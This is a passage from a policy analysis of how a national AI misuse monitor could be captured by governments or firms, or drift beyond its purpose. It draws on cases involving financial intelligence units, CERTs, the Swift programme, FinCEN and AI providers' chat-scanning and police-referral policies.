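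Cutting off a country also harms people who did nothing wrong. Colombian investigators lost a source of foreign leads because of something their president did, and victims of cross-border crime may have been harmed too.

### Financial powers used against critics

On 13 July 2020, Serbia's financial intelligence unit asked every commercial bank in the country for the accounts and transactions of 57 civil society groups, media outlets and individuals. The targets included investigative journalists, human rights lawyers and a film company. The request covered 18 months of records, including the payer and recipient of each transfer. Civic Initiatives' *Backgrounder on the case of “The List”* describes the request in detail, but the group was one of the targets and so is not neutral.

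The law allowed such a request only where there were grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The FIU's acting director said at a public event in October 2020 that he had no such suspicion and had used the provision because he had no other way to collect the information. The government said it wanted to assess risks across the nonprofit sector. In reply to questions from UN human rights experts, FATF said that an FIU's powers do not extend to unselective requests to banks for that sort of analysis. RFE/RL (2020) reported that the US embassy was also worried about what it called a "selective investigation".

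The Serbian case is a warning about federated designs as well as hubs, because the banks had kept their own records. The FIU had the legal power to make every bank answer the same question, so it didn't need a central database of everyone's payments. An AI misuse network in which every developer must answer a central body's queries would give whoever captured that body nearly the same reach as a hub that stored everything.

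Secrecy made the abuse harder to stop. The banks told the targets that the law forbade them to say whether they had received a request, and the FIU refused to release the document, saying it was confidential. The public learned of the request two weeks later, from a leak to a broadcaster. Monitors do need secrecy, because a fraudster who hears of an inquiry will move the money. Somebody other than the target therefore has to be able to check for abuse.

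Similar abuses have occurred elsewhere. Reimer, in *Weaponisation of the FATF Standards*, a guide for civil society groups, sorts them into five types:

- fishing for intelligence about critics
- freezing their bank accounts
- harassing and prosecuting their organisations
- detaining them before trial
- pursuing them abroad through the courts

RUSI's *FATF’s Recommendation 8* notes that Nicaragua used a 2022 law against money laundering to give itself new powers over civil society. ECNL (2026) finds that authoritarian governments also cite FATF's standards to justify laws against "foreign agents". As chair of the Egmont Group, Hennie Verbeek-Kusters said it had heard allegations that FIUs were coercing people who criticised their governments, and warned that this can be a sign of political interference.

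In the United States, a September 2025 presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, orders the Treasury to trace the funding of domestic terrorism and political violence. It also orders guidance for banks on filing suspicious activity reports about such funding (Arnold & Porter, *Turning Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the wider push as a response to left-wing activity, including pro-Palestinian protests (American Banker, *Banks weigh 'contradictory' orders on antifa, debanking*). In July 2026 he said that FinCEN, the American FIU, would be among the offices pursuing the finances of "radical left" and Islamic charities (AML Intelligence, *Challenge for EU/UK banks as US targets assets*, 2026).

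Bessent argues that groups which fund violence rely on the financial system and that the Treasury already has the tools to stop them. He also said that most charities are good, according to Grabien's transcript, *Scott Bessent on Left-Wing Terrorism*. Any government should trace money that pays for violence. The worry is that he named a political side before he named a crime. His statements show where the Treasury means to look, but they don't show that FinCEN has used a report against a group that broke no law. FinCEN has little structural protection against a future secretary who wants it to do so, since the Treasury secretary appoints its director.

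### Does the host ministry matter?

*Designing the Anti-Money Laundering Supervisor* (Bartolozzi, Gara and colleagues, 2019) scored financial intelligence units (FIUs) in 71 countries on 26 features of their governance, 17 of which concern independence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 48 FIUs inside the civil administration, usually a finance ministry, averaged 0.50 for independence, and the 17 inside police forces averaged 0.36. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for each country's wealth, size, legal system and quality of government.

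The comparison is partly circular because the host is one of the 17 indicators. But if each indicator counts equally, the host can change the average by at most 1/17, or about 0.06, and the gap is 0.14. More than half of the gap must therefore come from other indicators, such as who approves the budget and who hires the staff.

A more serious limit is that the scores describe rules on paper, mostly from evaluations made between 2005 and 2011. Police FIUs were more common in richer countries with less perceived corruption, where politicians may interfere less whatever the rules allow. The data therefore support keeping an AI misuse hub out of the police, but they can't show how often anyone actually pressured an FIU. They also don't compare ministries, which matters for AI because a hub in a commerce department, whose job includes promoting the industry, would face different pressures from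 one in an interior ministry.

The same study found that more independent FIUs also tended to have stronger accountability requirements. This is reassuring, because an independent monitor that is accountable to nobody could start to serve its own interests.

### National CERTs inside intelligence agencies

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) face a similar risk of capture, because many of the people who know most about hacking work for intelligence agencies. Britain moved its national CERT from the Cabinet Office into the new National Cyber Security Centre in 2016 and made the centre part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Canada and Australia made similar moves in 2018. Germany keeps its cyber security office under the interior ministry, separate from its foreign intelligence service.

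The British arrangement lets the NCSC warn firms about attacks that only secret intelligence reveals. It also avoids the need for two first-rate teams, which a country may struggle to staff. But GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting British ones, so a firm that reports an unknown software flaw to the NCSC is telling an organisation that might prefer to use the flaw rather than have it fixed. Morgus, Skierka and colleagues warned in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) that close ties to intelligence agencies or police can cost a national CERT the trust it depends on.

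Britain has responded by publishing procedures. In 2018 GCHQ explained how it decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, with disclosure as the default. The following year the NCSC agreed not to pass an organisation's confidential information to the data protection regulator without its consent. The consent rule gives firms one less reason to keep quiet about incidents, and they would notice if the NCSC broke it, but they cannot check GCHQ's decisions on individual flaws. Nobody seems to have measured whether British firms report less than they would to an independent CERT, so the argument that they do rests mostly on plausible guesses about what companies fear.

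AI developers would have a similar fear. A trick that makes a leading model help with hacking is as useful to an intelligence agency as a software flaw, and a monitor that learned of such a trick would have to decide whom to tell. MI5's new AI threat centre will face that decision if companies start telling it about these tricks.

### Carnegie Mellon and the Tor network

The world's first CERT, the CERT Coordination Center, belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department funds. For decades researchers had trusted the center with unfixed security flaws. In July 2014, two of the institute's researchers withdrew a conference talk on how to unmask users of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Later that month the Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops Tor's software, announced that someone had run computers on the network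 for about five months to try to identify users.

In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called the allegation inaccurate. The university said it complied with lawful subpoenas and received no funding for doing so. A February 2016 court order in a case about the drug marketplace Silk Road 2.0 settled part of the dispute, stating that the institute had identified the defendant's internet address during Defense Department-funded research on Tor and that investigators had obtained it with a subpoena.

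The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the center had lost its credibility as an honest broker. It is harder to say how much trust it lost in practice, because it went on coordinating the disclosure of flaws and nobody published a count of the researchers who stopped using it. Since the data existed, the FBI could obtain it by subpoena without controlling the institute. If an AI misuse hub promised developers that the police would never see their reports, the promise would offer little protection unless a law backed it or the hub deleted the data.

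### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the incident channel

The American government has put an official with other matters to settle with AI companies in charge of collecting their incident reports. Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official designing the incident channel for the White House's AI task force, has said the government will use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

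His department was already in court with one of the companies that would have to report. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the two rulings that followed. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

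The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the company disputed the action and described the trigger as a jailbreak that worked only in limited circumstances. The models returned on 30 June after the company reached an agreement with the government. Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the way the government exercised control "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

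A developer that finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it might take its best product off the market for weeks. Andrew Ferguson, another of the task force's four leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, adds that the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff. No law therefore limits what it may do with a report.

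Michael's approach has some merit, since laboratories have been slow to report and a credible threat may speed them up. The channel is unfinished, so none of this proves that officials have misused a report. But officials judge what counts as cooperation, so a company could face the threat for resisting a military contract as easily as for hiding an incident.

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared staff from government and industry would share classified information about threats such as biological weapons. She would bar officials from using companies' information for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and keep the center out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic policing. Companies would send suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts but no identifiable user logs. These limits would make the center poorly suited to catching the fraud ring from earlier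 sections, because an analyst can connect the ring's accounts only through phone numbers and cards. They make more sense for threats like biological weapons, where officials mainly need to know what offenders are trying to do with a model.

### Monitors that firms run or pay for

Companies could also monitor themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Its staff would understand the technology, and a minister couldn't easily turn it against political opponents, but the firms running it would decide what counts as a failure.

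Other industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other firms. The programme had no real penalties at the time. American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects its members' plants, and poor ratings can raise their insurance costs. It is also backed by a federal regulator that can close plants.

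AI companies are in some ways more like the nuclear operators, since one company's disaster could lead to new rules for all of them, which gives them a reason to police one another's technical safety. They have less reason to police misuse such as fraud, because a scam that costs each victim a few thousand dollars will not threaten the industry's survival, and each banned account is a lost customer. An industry body might therefore be strict about weapons but relaxed about fraud.

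Centres that depend on members' fees have a milder form of this problem. Members now fund the Multi-State ISAC, but they are potential victims of the attacks it watches for, so they want it to find as much as possible. A misuse centre funded by AI developers might have to criticise its own funders' safeguards. Having banks and telecoms firms on its board would help, because they bear some of the costs when AI companies miss a fraud.

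### One hub or many nodes

*The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), by the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, examines the 9/11 Commission's plan to unify American intelligence agencies and the congressional committees that oversee them. O'Connell argued that reformers had paid too little attention to the benefits of duplication. Rival agencies can catch one another's errors, and an agency with no rival may find it easier to intrude on people's liberties. Unification can also improve coordination and clarify responsibility, so she treated the choice as a trade-off that depends partly on how legislators organise their oversight.

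Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance somebody has captured a central hub, and that courts, legislators and journalists would notice three times out of four. The chance of an unnoticed capture is then 2.5%, but it would affect monitoring across the whole economy. Now suppose that ten sector nodes each have a 20% chance of capture because they are closer to their industries, and that outsiders would notice only one case in four because they have to divide the same total attention among ten nodes. Each node then has a 15% chance of unnoticed capture. On average, one or two of the ten would be captured without outsiders noticing at any time, but the chance of losing all ten at once would be tiny.

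Under these assumptions, the hub is safer on average, but the nodes are safer in the worst case. Outsiders would have to notice seven out of eight captured nodes to bring the nodes' average down to the hub's level. That might be realistic for a bank regulator that legislators question every year, but not for a trade association's fraud centre that journalists don't know about.

The worst-case advantage also depends on who captures the monitor. A chatbot company with influence over the AI industry's centre probably has none over the banks' centre. A government that appoints the heads of all ten regulators can capture them together, so putting some nodes in private hands or under regional governments protects against it much better than creating more national agencies. A company would find it harder to capture a hub that also answers to banks, police and victims' groups. A country should therefore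 lean towards nodes if it mainly fears its own government, and towards a hub if it mainly fears its AI companies.

### Safeguards and how well they have worked

| Safeguard | Main captor it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms and appointment on merit for the head | Government | Weak, because at least eight FIU heads lost their posts early or had reappointments stall within two years |
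| Separate premises, servers and budget | Government and security agencies | Associated with FIUs outside the police, but measured only on paper |
| Loss of access to foreign partners' data | Government | Nigeria changed its law, while Colombia's investigators bore the cost of their president's disclosure |
| Legal grounds for each request about a person | Government and security agencies | Serbia had this rule, and its FIU made the request anyway |
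| Review by the courts | Government | Mixed and slow in the Anthropic case |
| Outside regulator above an industry body | Firms | Worked better for nuclear operators than voluntary promises did for chemical firms |

The figure on FIU heads comes from AML Intelligence's *Egmont Group under fire for failing to back country FIU heads*, which also reports that others had spoken of threats from political and business interests. Rules about appointments are evidently not enough on their own. The last requirement in the Egmont Group's new charter is therefore that assessors look at how an FIU's governance works in practice as well as at its structure.

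People outside government also need a way to complain. According to MONEYVAL's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, FATF introduced a procedure in 2025 for identifying and addressing harm that its standards cause to nonprofits, and MONEYVAL, the European body that reviews compliance, adopted its own version. Both procedures are too new to judge, and neither can help people who don't know that an FIU has their records. No one on Serbia's list knew until the leak.

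To guard against capture, an AI misuse monitor could record the reason for every search about a named person and let an independent inspector read the log. The inspector should report to the legislature, including its opposition members, because a government could otherwise capture the inspector too. In a federated design, each node would need to keep its own log of the questions it received, so that nobody could hide a request like Serbia's by altering the centre's records.

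Searching the log would catch improper inquiries but miss the cases that a captured monitor dropped. The inspector could look for those by rereading a random sample of closed files. If a monitor closed 200 serious cases in a year, five of them to protect a friend, rereading 40 would give about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the five. The inspector would still have to recognise that the case was improperly closed, which is easier if the file includes the original evidence from the bank or AI company and not just the monitor's summary.

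## Does monitoring spread beyond its original purpose?

Honest officials can widen a monitoring system one sensible step at a time until it does things that nobody would have approved at the start. Scholars usually call this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism but none had analysed it. He defined it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Creep differs from ordinary reform because it is imperceptible. When a legislature debates a new use of police data and votes for it, opponents have a chance to object.

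A national hub set up to catch voice-cloning fraud could gain a new purpose if tax inspectors searched its records for undeclared income. It could gain new users, such as immigration officers with their own logins. It could collect new data, recording whole conversations as well as phone numbers and card details. It could also keep its records longer, so that a flag an analyst dismissed is still on file when the person applies for a job ten years later. These changes reinforce one another, because new users bring their own purposes and then argue for keeping the data longer.

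### The Treasury and Swift

Shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering Swift to hand over copies of banks' payment messages so that it could trace terrorists' finances. Until the end of 2009, Swift kept the messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so the Treasury could obtain messages about payments between two European banks.

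The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, nearly five years after it began. By then Swift had obtained an outside auditor and the right to have its own staff stop a search, but its banks' customers did not know about the programme. Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift, a Belgian company, had broken the country's law, but cleared it two years later.

In January 2010 Swift began keeping European messages in Europe, beyond the reach of the American orders. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains that the two sides then needed an agreement to continue the programme. This gave European legislators a say that they had lacked for eight years. The European Parliament rejected the first version. It approved a second in July 2010 on condition that Europol could block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission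 welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*.

Under the agreement, the Treasury requests data each month for the message types and regions it considers relevant. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and Swift then sends the data in bulk. Treasury analysts can search the data only after entering a reason that links the subject to terrorism.

Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the early written requests were too vague to verify and that Europol had approved them anyway. In the three years to November 2021, Europol checked 33 requests in an average of two days each and never had to ask for more information. The Commission attributes this to better paperwork from the Treasury. Less careful checking would produce much the same record, though Europol's data protection officer also advises on every request.

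The programme's stated purpose has stayed the same, but the threats that count as terrorism have changed. In its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, the Treasury recommended adding three jurisdictions because of racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists. It also recommended dropping three other jurisdictions and two types of message that had produced little.

The clearest growth has been in use by European authorities. The agreement lets them request searches from the Treasury, and they do so far more often than they used to.

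| Date of joint review | Months covered | European requests | Requests per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| October 2012 | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| April 2014 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| March 2016 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
| January 2019 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| March 2022 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

The EU was at first the programme's main objector but is now one of its main beneficiaries, with almost half of the leads going to Europol. Both sides publicly agreed to this sharing, so it hardly counts as creep under Koops's definition, but the benefit to the EU helps explain why such programmes rarely end.

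A limit on one programme also does not restrict others. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had been reading Swift traffic by other means, and the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission accepted American assurances that the US government had taken no messages from Swift in the EU except under the agreement. The US Treasury repeated those assurances for the 2022 review.

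### Copies of suspicious activity reports

American suspicious activity reports have spread much further, mainly because FinCEN lets other agencies copy them. FinCEN reports that officials searched its records more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Those records also include reports of large cash transactions and foreign accounts. Only 2.52 million of the searches used FinCEN's own tool, which is open to 464 agencies. The other 96% came from certain federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems.

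The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) mostly covers conditions in 2019. FinCEN began signing agreements to give agencies bulk copies of the data in 2005, but it had no record of why it offered them or of its reviews of agencies' requests. By 2019 eleven agencies had given about 35,000 people access to their copies, compared with about 14,000 outside officials who used FinCEN's own system. FinCEN's rules required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years, but the auditors found no evidence that it had done so. One bank regulator had held bulk data for over ten years without a written agreement.

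This comes close to what Koops describes, because even the people running the system couldn't say how it had changed or why. FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations. It says it now reassesses agencies every five years, and it cut off the bank regulator's bulk access in 2022.

The number of agencies with access has fallen slightly from 472 in fiscal 2023 (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2023*, 2024). The law has let officials use the reports for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations from the beginning, so many of the searches that alarm critics are within the original purpose. Inflation has brought more transactions under the reporting rule without any decision to expand it. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold that dates from 1972, when that sum bought what more than $70,000 buys today. Firms filed 21.5 million of these cash reports in fiscal 2025.

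### The FBI and the banks

The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) accuses the FBI of reversing a system in which banks are supposed to identify suspicious activity themselves and then report it to the government. The committee found that after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the FBI told banks whom or what it considered suspicious and encouraged them to file reports, which it could then read without a warrant. According to a whistleblower, Bank of America also gave the FBI, without any legal order, a list of everyone who had used its cards in the Washington area around that date.

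A later letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025) to the FBI director describes a document that showed banks how to filter payments using words such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP". It also mentions purchases of religious texts as a possible sign of extremism.

The committee's Republican majority wrote these accounts to make a case against the bureau, and included little about why investigators wanted the information days after a violent attack. Police routinely tell banks what patterns to look for, which makes fraud easier to catch. But unlike a pattern such as many small transfers to a new account, which points to a crime, a political slogan would match a large part of the electorate.

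In August 2026, two Democratic and two Republican legislators asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine whether the FBI and FinCEN had used informal directives to make banks carry out "dragnet" searches (letter from Senator Wyden's office, 2026). They want to know whether agencies have been bypassing Section 314(a), the procedure for asking banks about suspects, which requires specific identifiers.

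### Fusion centres

American states and cities set up fusion centres after 2001 so that local police and federal agents could share information about terrorism. Most places have too little terrorism to keep a team of analysts busy, and by 2012 many of the more than 70 centres had widened their remit to "all crimes" or "all hazards".

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining the centres and published its findings in October 2012. It reviewed 13 months of reports by homeland security staff posted to the centres. Reviewers in Washington had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, some because they might have breached privacy protections, but the department kept cancelled drafts for a year or more. Of the 386 unclassified reports that went out, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and the subcommittee found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat.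 The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. It replied that the subcommittee had used out-of-date information and misunderstood the centres' work.

Taking on new purposes may have helped the centres survive. A centre that finds no terrorists can justify its budget with its work on burglaries and storm warnings, and avoid questions about whether it was needed. An AI misuse monitor set up to watch for biological weapons would face the same pressure to take on other work, because it would see very few real cases and its staff would have little to do.

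### What a conversation gives away

The August 2026 letter lists religion, political causes, medical clinics and travel among the things an official could learn from bank records. But the official has to infer these from a payee's name and a sum of money. A chatbot user may write them down, along with reasons, doubts and plans, and often details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to the service's terms.

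A conversation is therefore useful for far more purposes than a payment record. An archive of conversations could interest a fraud squad, an immigration office, an employer or a divorce lawyer. New purposes are also easy to add. A bank needs past cases to train a detector for a new crime, as the payment experiments showed, but a company that uses a language model to scan chats may only have to add a sentence to the model's instructions.

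### What developers scan and whom they report

AI providers screen conversations in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers check prompts and answers as they pass through, and slower, more thorough ones review what the fast ones flag. Other software periodically searches stored logs for problems that the live checks missed, which requires the company to keep those logs. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps chats for five years if users let it train on them and normally for 30 days if they don't. It can keep flagged conversations for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven years.

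In the same month, OpenAI said that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may contact the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for privacy. In September it made an exception for users under 18 with suicidal thoughts. It said that it would try to reach their parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

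OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police after a mass shooting in Canada. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 after its systems detected violent content. Staff had discussed telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new criteria.

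This case is the strongest argument for giving police more access. The company had the warning eight months before the killings, people had read it, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort. It is less certain that a call would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once taken guns away, which were later returned. Still, officers who knew about the chats might have treated the next visit differently.

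A low threshold for referring users to police also harms people, though this harm gets less attention. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it referred all of them, police would visit distressed people who had thought they were talking in private, and many others would stop asking for help.

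The best measurements of how people react to surveillance predate chatbots. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. Chatbot users may react less strongly to a published referral policy than those readers did to news of a secret government programme, but they also reveal far more than which article they opened.

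OpenAI announced each of its changes, so they don't fit Koops's definition neatly. But within six months its policy, which first covered imminent threats to other people, expanded to some cases of self-harm and then to threats that were not imminent. Each change responded to a real danger, and no legislature voted on any of them.

### Demands for chat records

Governments and courts also ask AI companies for users' conversations. OpenAI reported fewer than a hundred government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, which is few for a service of its size. In October 2025 Forbes described what appeared to be the first known federal warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators wanted to identify the account.

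Courts have used chats for purposes unrelated to crime. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order stopped applying to new chats in September. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The newspaper had a legitimate reason, since it wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. But the users had no part in the dispute, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that removing identifying details doesn't reliably stop others from recovering sensitive information.

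Users can't assume that their conversations with an AI model are protected like conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case were not privileged.

### Would leaving the data with firms prevent creep?

When firms keep the records, each new use takes effort, because an official has to write a request and somebody has to answer it. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent banks and other firms 1,065 requests under section 314(a). Officials ran 60,000 times as many searches of records the government already held. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since one request goes to nearly 14,000 institutions and an investigator may run dozens of searches on one suspect. Even if each request counted as a hundred searches, the ratio would still be 600 to one.

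But demands for data held by firms can multiply too, even without a government database. Google used to store the movements of many of its users, and police realised they could ask a judge for the identities of everyone near a crime scene. Google received 982 of these "geofence" warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. It ended most of them by announcing in December 2023 that it would store the data on users' phones instead, where it could not search the data.

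Storing data on users' phones does not always prevent its use for other purposes. Singapore's contact-tracing app for Covid-19 kept records of encounters on each user's phone, and ministers said that only contact tracers would use the records. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents had joined, the government admitted that police could order people to hand over the data under the ordinary criminal code and had done so in a murder investigation.

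Firms also differ in how much they resist. Bank of America handed over its list voluntarily, according to the whistleblower, while at least one other bank asked the FBI for legal process. An agency that can choose among many firms can start with the most cooperative. If four AI companies each held part of the fraud ring's records, customers of the company with the weakest legal department would have the least protection.

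Scattered demands for records are also harder to count. FinCEN can state how many times officials searched its records, but the Justice Department told Senator Wyden in October 2024 that it compiles no statistics on whether it notifies people when it obtains their bank records. The department that helped to fund the fusion centres likewise could not say how much it had spent on them. A distributed system puts more obstacles in front of each new use, but a hub makes it easier for outsiders to notice that use has grown, unless it hands out bulk copies of its data.

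### Purpose limits

Limits on what data can be used for work best when they are narrow and someone checks compliance before the data is used. The Swift agreement names one purpose, fighting terrorism, and requires analysts to justify each search. FinCEN's law lists so many purposes that it rules out very little.

A promise to limit how data is used is weak without a law behind it. After the outcry over its contact-tracing app, Singapore passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. The law was stricter than the criminal code but still allowed more than ministers had first told the public.

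An AI misuse hub would need a list of specific offences, such as fraud above a certain sum or attempts to make a biological weapon, and a rule that only the legislature can extend the list. "AI misuse" would be too vague a purpose, since nearly any crime could soon involve a chatbot.

### Query logs and reviewers

The strongest evidence for checking searches comes from the Swift programme. Independent overseers, three employed by Swift and one by the Commission, checked all 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021, most of them as they happened. They queried 697 and blocked 114 that were too broad. Review teams from the EU and the US also examined a sample of 20 and found nothing wrong. That sample is weak evidence on its own, because even if one search in twenty had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have included no improper searches 36% of the time.

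The programme averages only 828 searches a month, so every one can be checked. Checking every search of FinCEN's data would take more than a thousand full-time reviewers, at two minutes a search.

Rules that slow down searches are an easier way to limit misuse. The FBI has acknowledged misusing data collected under Section 702, an American law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, to look up people involved in the Capitol riot and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes both cases. In 2021 and 2022 the bureau stopped including this data in searches by default, and began requiring written reasons for searches about Americans and a lawyer's approval for large batches. The government's transparency reports show that searches about Americans fell from nearly 3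 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. A single hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, so the rules explain only part of the fall, but the drop is still very large when those searches are excluded.

GAO reported that FinCEN planned stricter controls for its newer database of company owners, including annual audits and monitoring of officials' searches. Searches fell between June 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). The controls may have had little to do with this, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners, which left much less to search.

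### Deletion dates

Deletion is the only limit that also protects people from uses nobody has thought of yet. The Treasury must delete Swift messages that its analysts have not extracted within five years, and its system has done this automatically since January 2018. In September 2020 the Treasury found a copy of older data that staff had accidentally saved while moving files to new storage. Analysts had never been able to search the copy, and auditors watched it being deleted a week later.

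A larger gap in the rule is that "extracted" messages have no fixed deletion date. A message counts as extracted once an analyst opens it, even if the analyst closes it after a few seconds. The EU's reviewers received no assurance that extracted messages are ever deleted, and in three years the Treasury identified none that needed deleting. It was working on a way to return unused messages to the main pool, where the five-year limit would apply. An AI misuse monitor could easily repeat this mistake by setting a short deadline for raw data and none for flags that analysts had reviewed and dismissed.

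Courts can also override a deletion date, as one did for OpenAI's user data in 2025. A date set by statute is harder to override than one set by a company's privacy policy, though a judge may still order a firm to preserve evidence for a case.

### Independent audit

The Treasury's inspector general found that records on FinCEN's bulk copies were missing, which no outsider could have discovered. But the auditors began work in June 2019 and did not publish until February 2026, when most of their evidence was more than six years old. They had not yet published their report on how FinCEN monitors agencies' use of the data.

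Auditors sometimes favour wider use of monitoring data. GAO (2020) warned that police agencies without direct access to FinCEN's data might be underusing it, and recommended that FinCEN promote wider use. That was reasonable advice, since GAO had been asked whether the reports were useful, but somebody must also have the separate job of checking whether they are used properly.

In the United States that job partly belongs to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which judged in November 2020 that the Swift programme was thoughtfully designed and protected privacy appropriately. The board also played a major part in exposing violations of Section 702. By April 2026 it had one member, who issued a report supporting the Section 702 powers, and critics told Nextgov that it was no longer the independent, multi-member body Congress had intended. A law setting up an AI misuse monitor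 could guard against this by suspending searches about named people, except in emergencies, whenever the auditor's post is vacant for more than a few months, which would give a government that wanted the searches a reason to fill the post.

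## Can the two designs be combined?

A hub is better at detecting misuse mostly because it can compare everyone's records, but storing those records in one place causes most of its drawbacks. A mixed design tries to compare the records without storing them centrally. The United States already does this with section 314(a) requests, in which FinCEN sends out a question and thousands of banks search their own records for the answer.

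European systems divide the work in other ways. An EU portal collects reports of software flaws centrally and passes them to national teams. FIU.net lets Europe's financial intelligence units (FIUs) look for suspects they have in common. MISP is a free platform for sharing threat information in a common format, without a central hub. TMNL, the Dutch banks' joint monitor, analysed payments centrally until it closed in 2024.

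| System | Intake | Storage | Analysis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU portal for product flaws | One portal | National teams, with a copy at the EU agency | National teams | Manufacturers and national teams |
| FIU.net | Each FIU | Each FIU | Each FIU, using filters from the others | Each country |
| MISP | Each member | Each member, with copies of what others share | Each member's server | Each member |
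| TMNL | Banks | Coded records at the centre | The centre | Banks |

### One form for 27 countries

Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a portal for these reports on the same day. According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. It sends both to the national CERT of the country where it has its main EU base, and that CERT forwards them to the CERTs of other countries where the product is on sale. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*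 (2026) states that the first CERT may delay forwarding in exceptional circumstances.

The portal is less than three months old, so its record is short. Companies have to type each notification into a web form because the first version can't accept automatic filings from their software. This is workable for a manufacturer with a few serious flaws a year, but not for an AI company that bans thousands of accounts a month. A company's newly registered representative can file up to 20 notifications before the CERT has verified their link to the company. This rule would suit misuse reporting well, because it lets a small firm report at once but stops an impostor from flooding the system.

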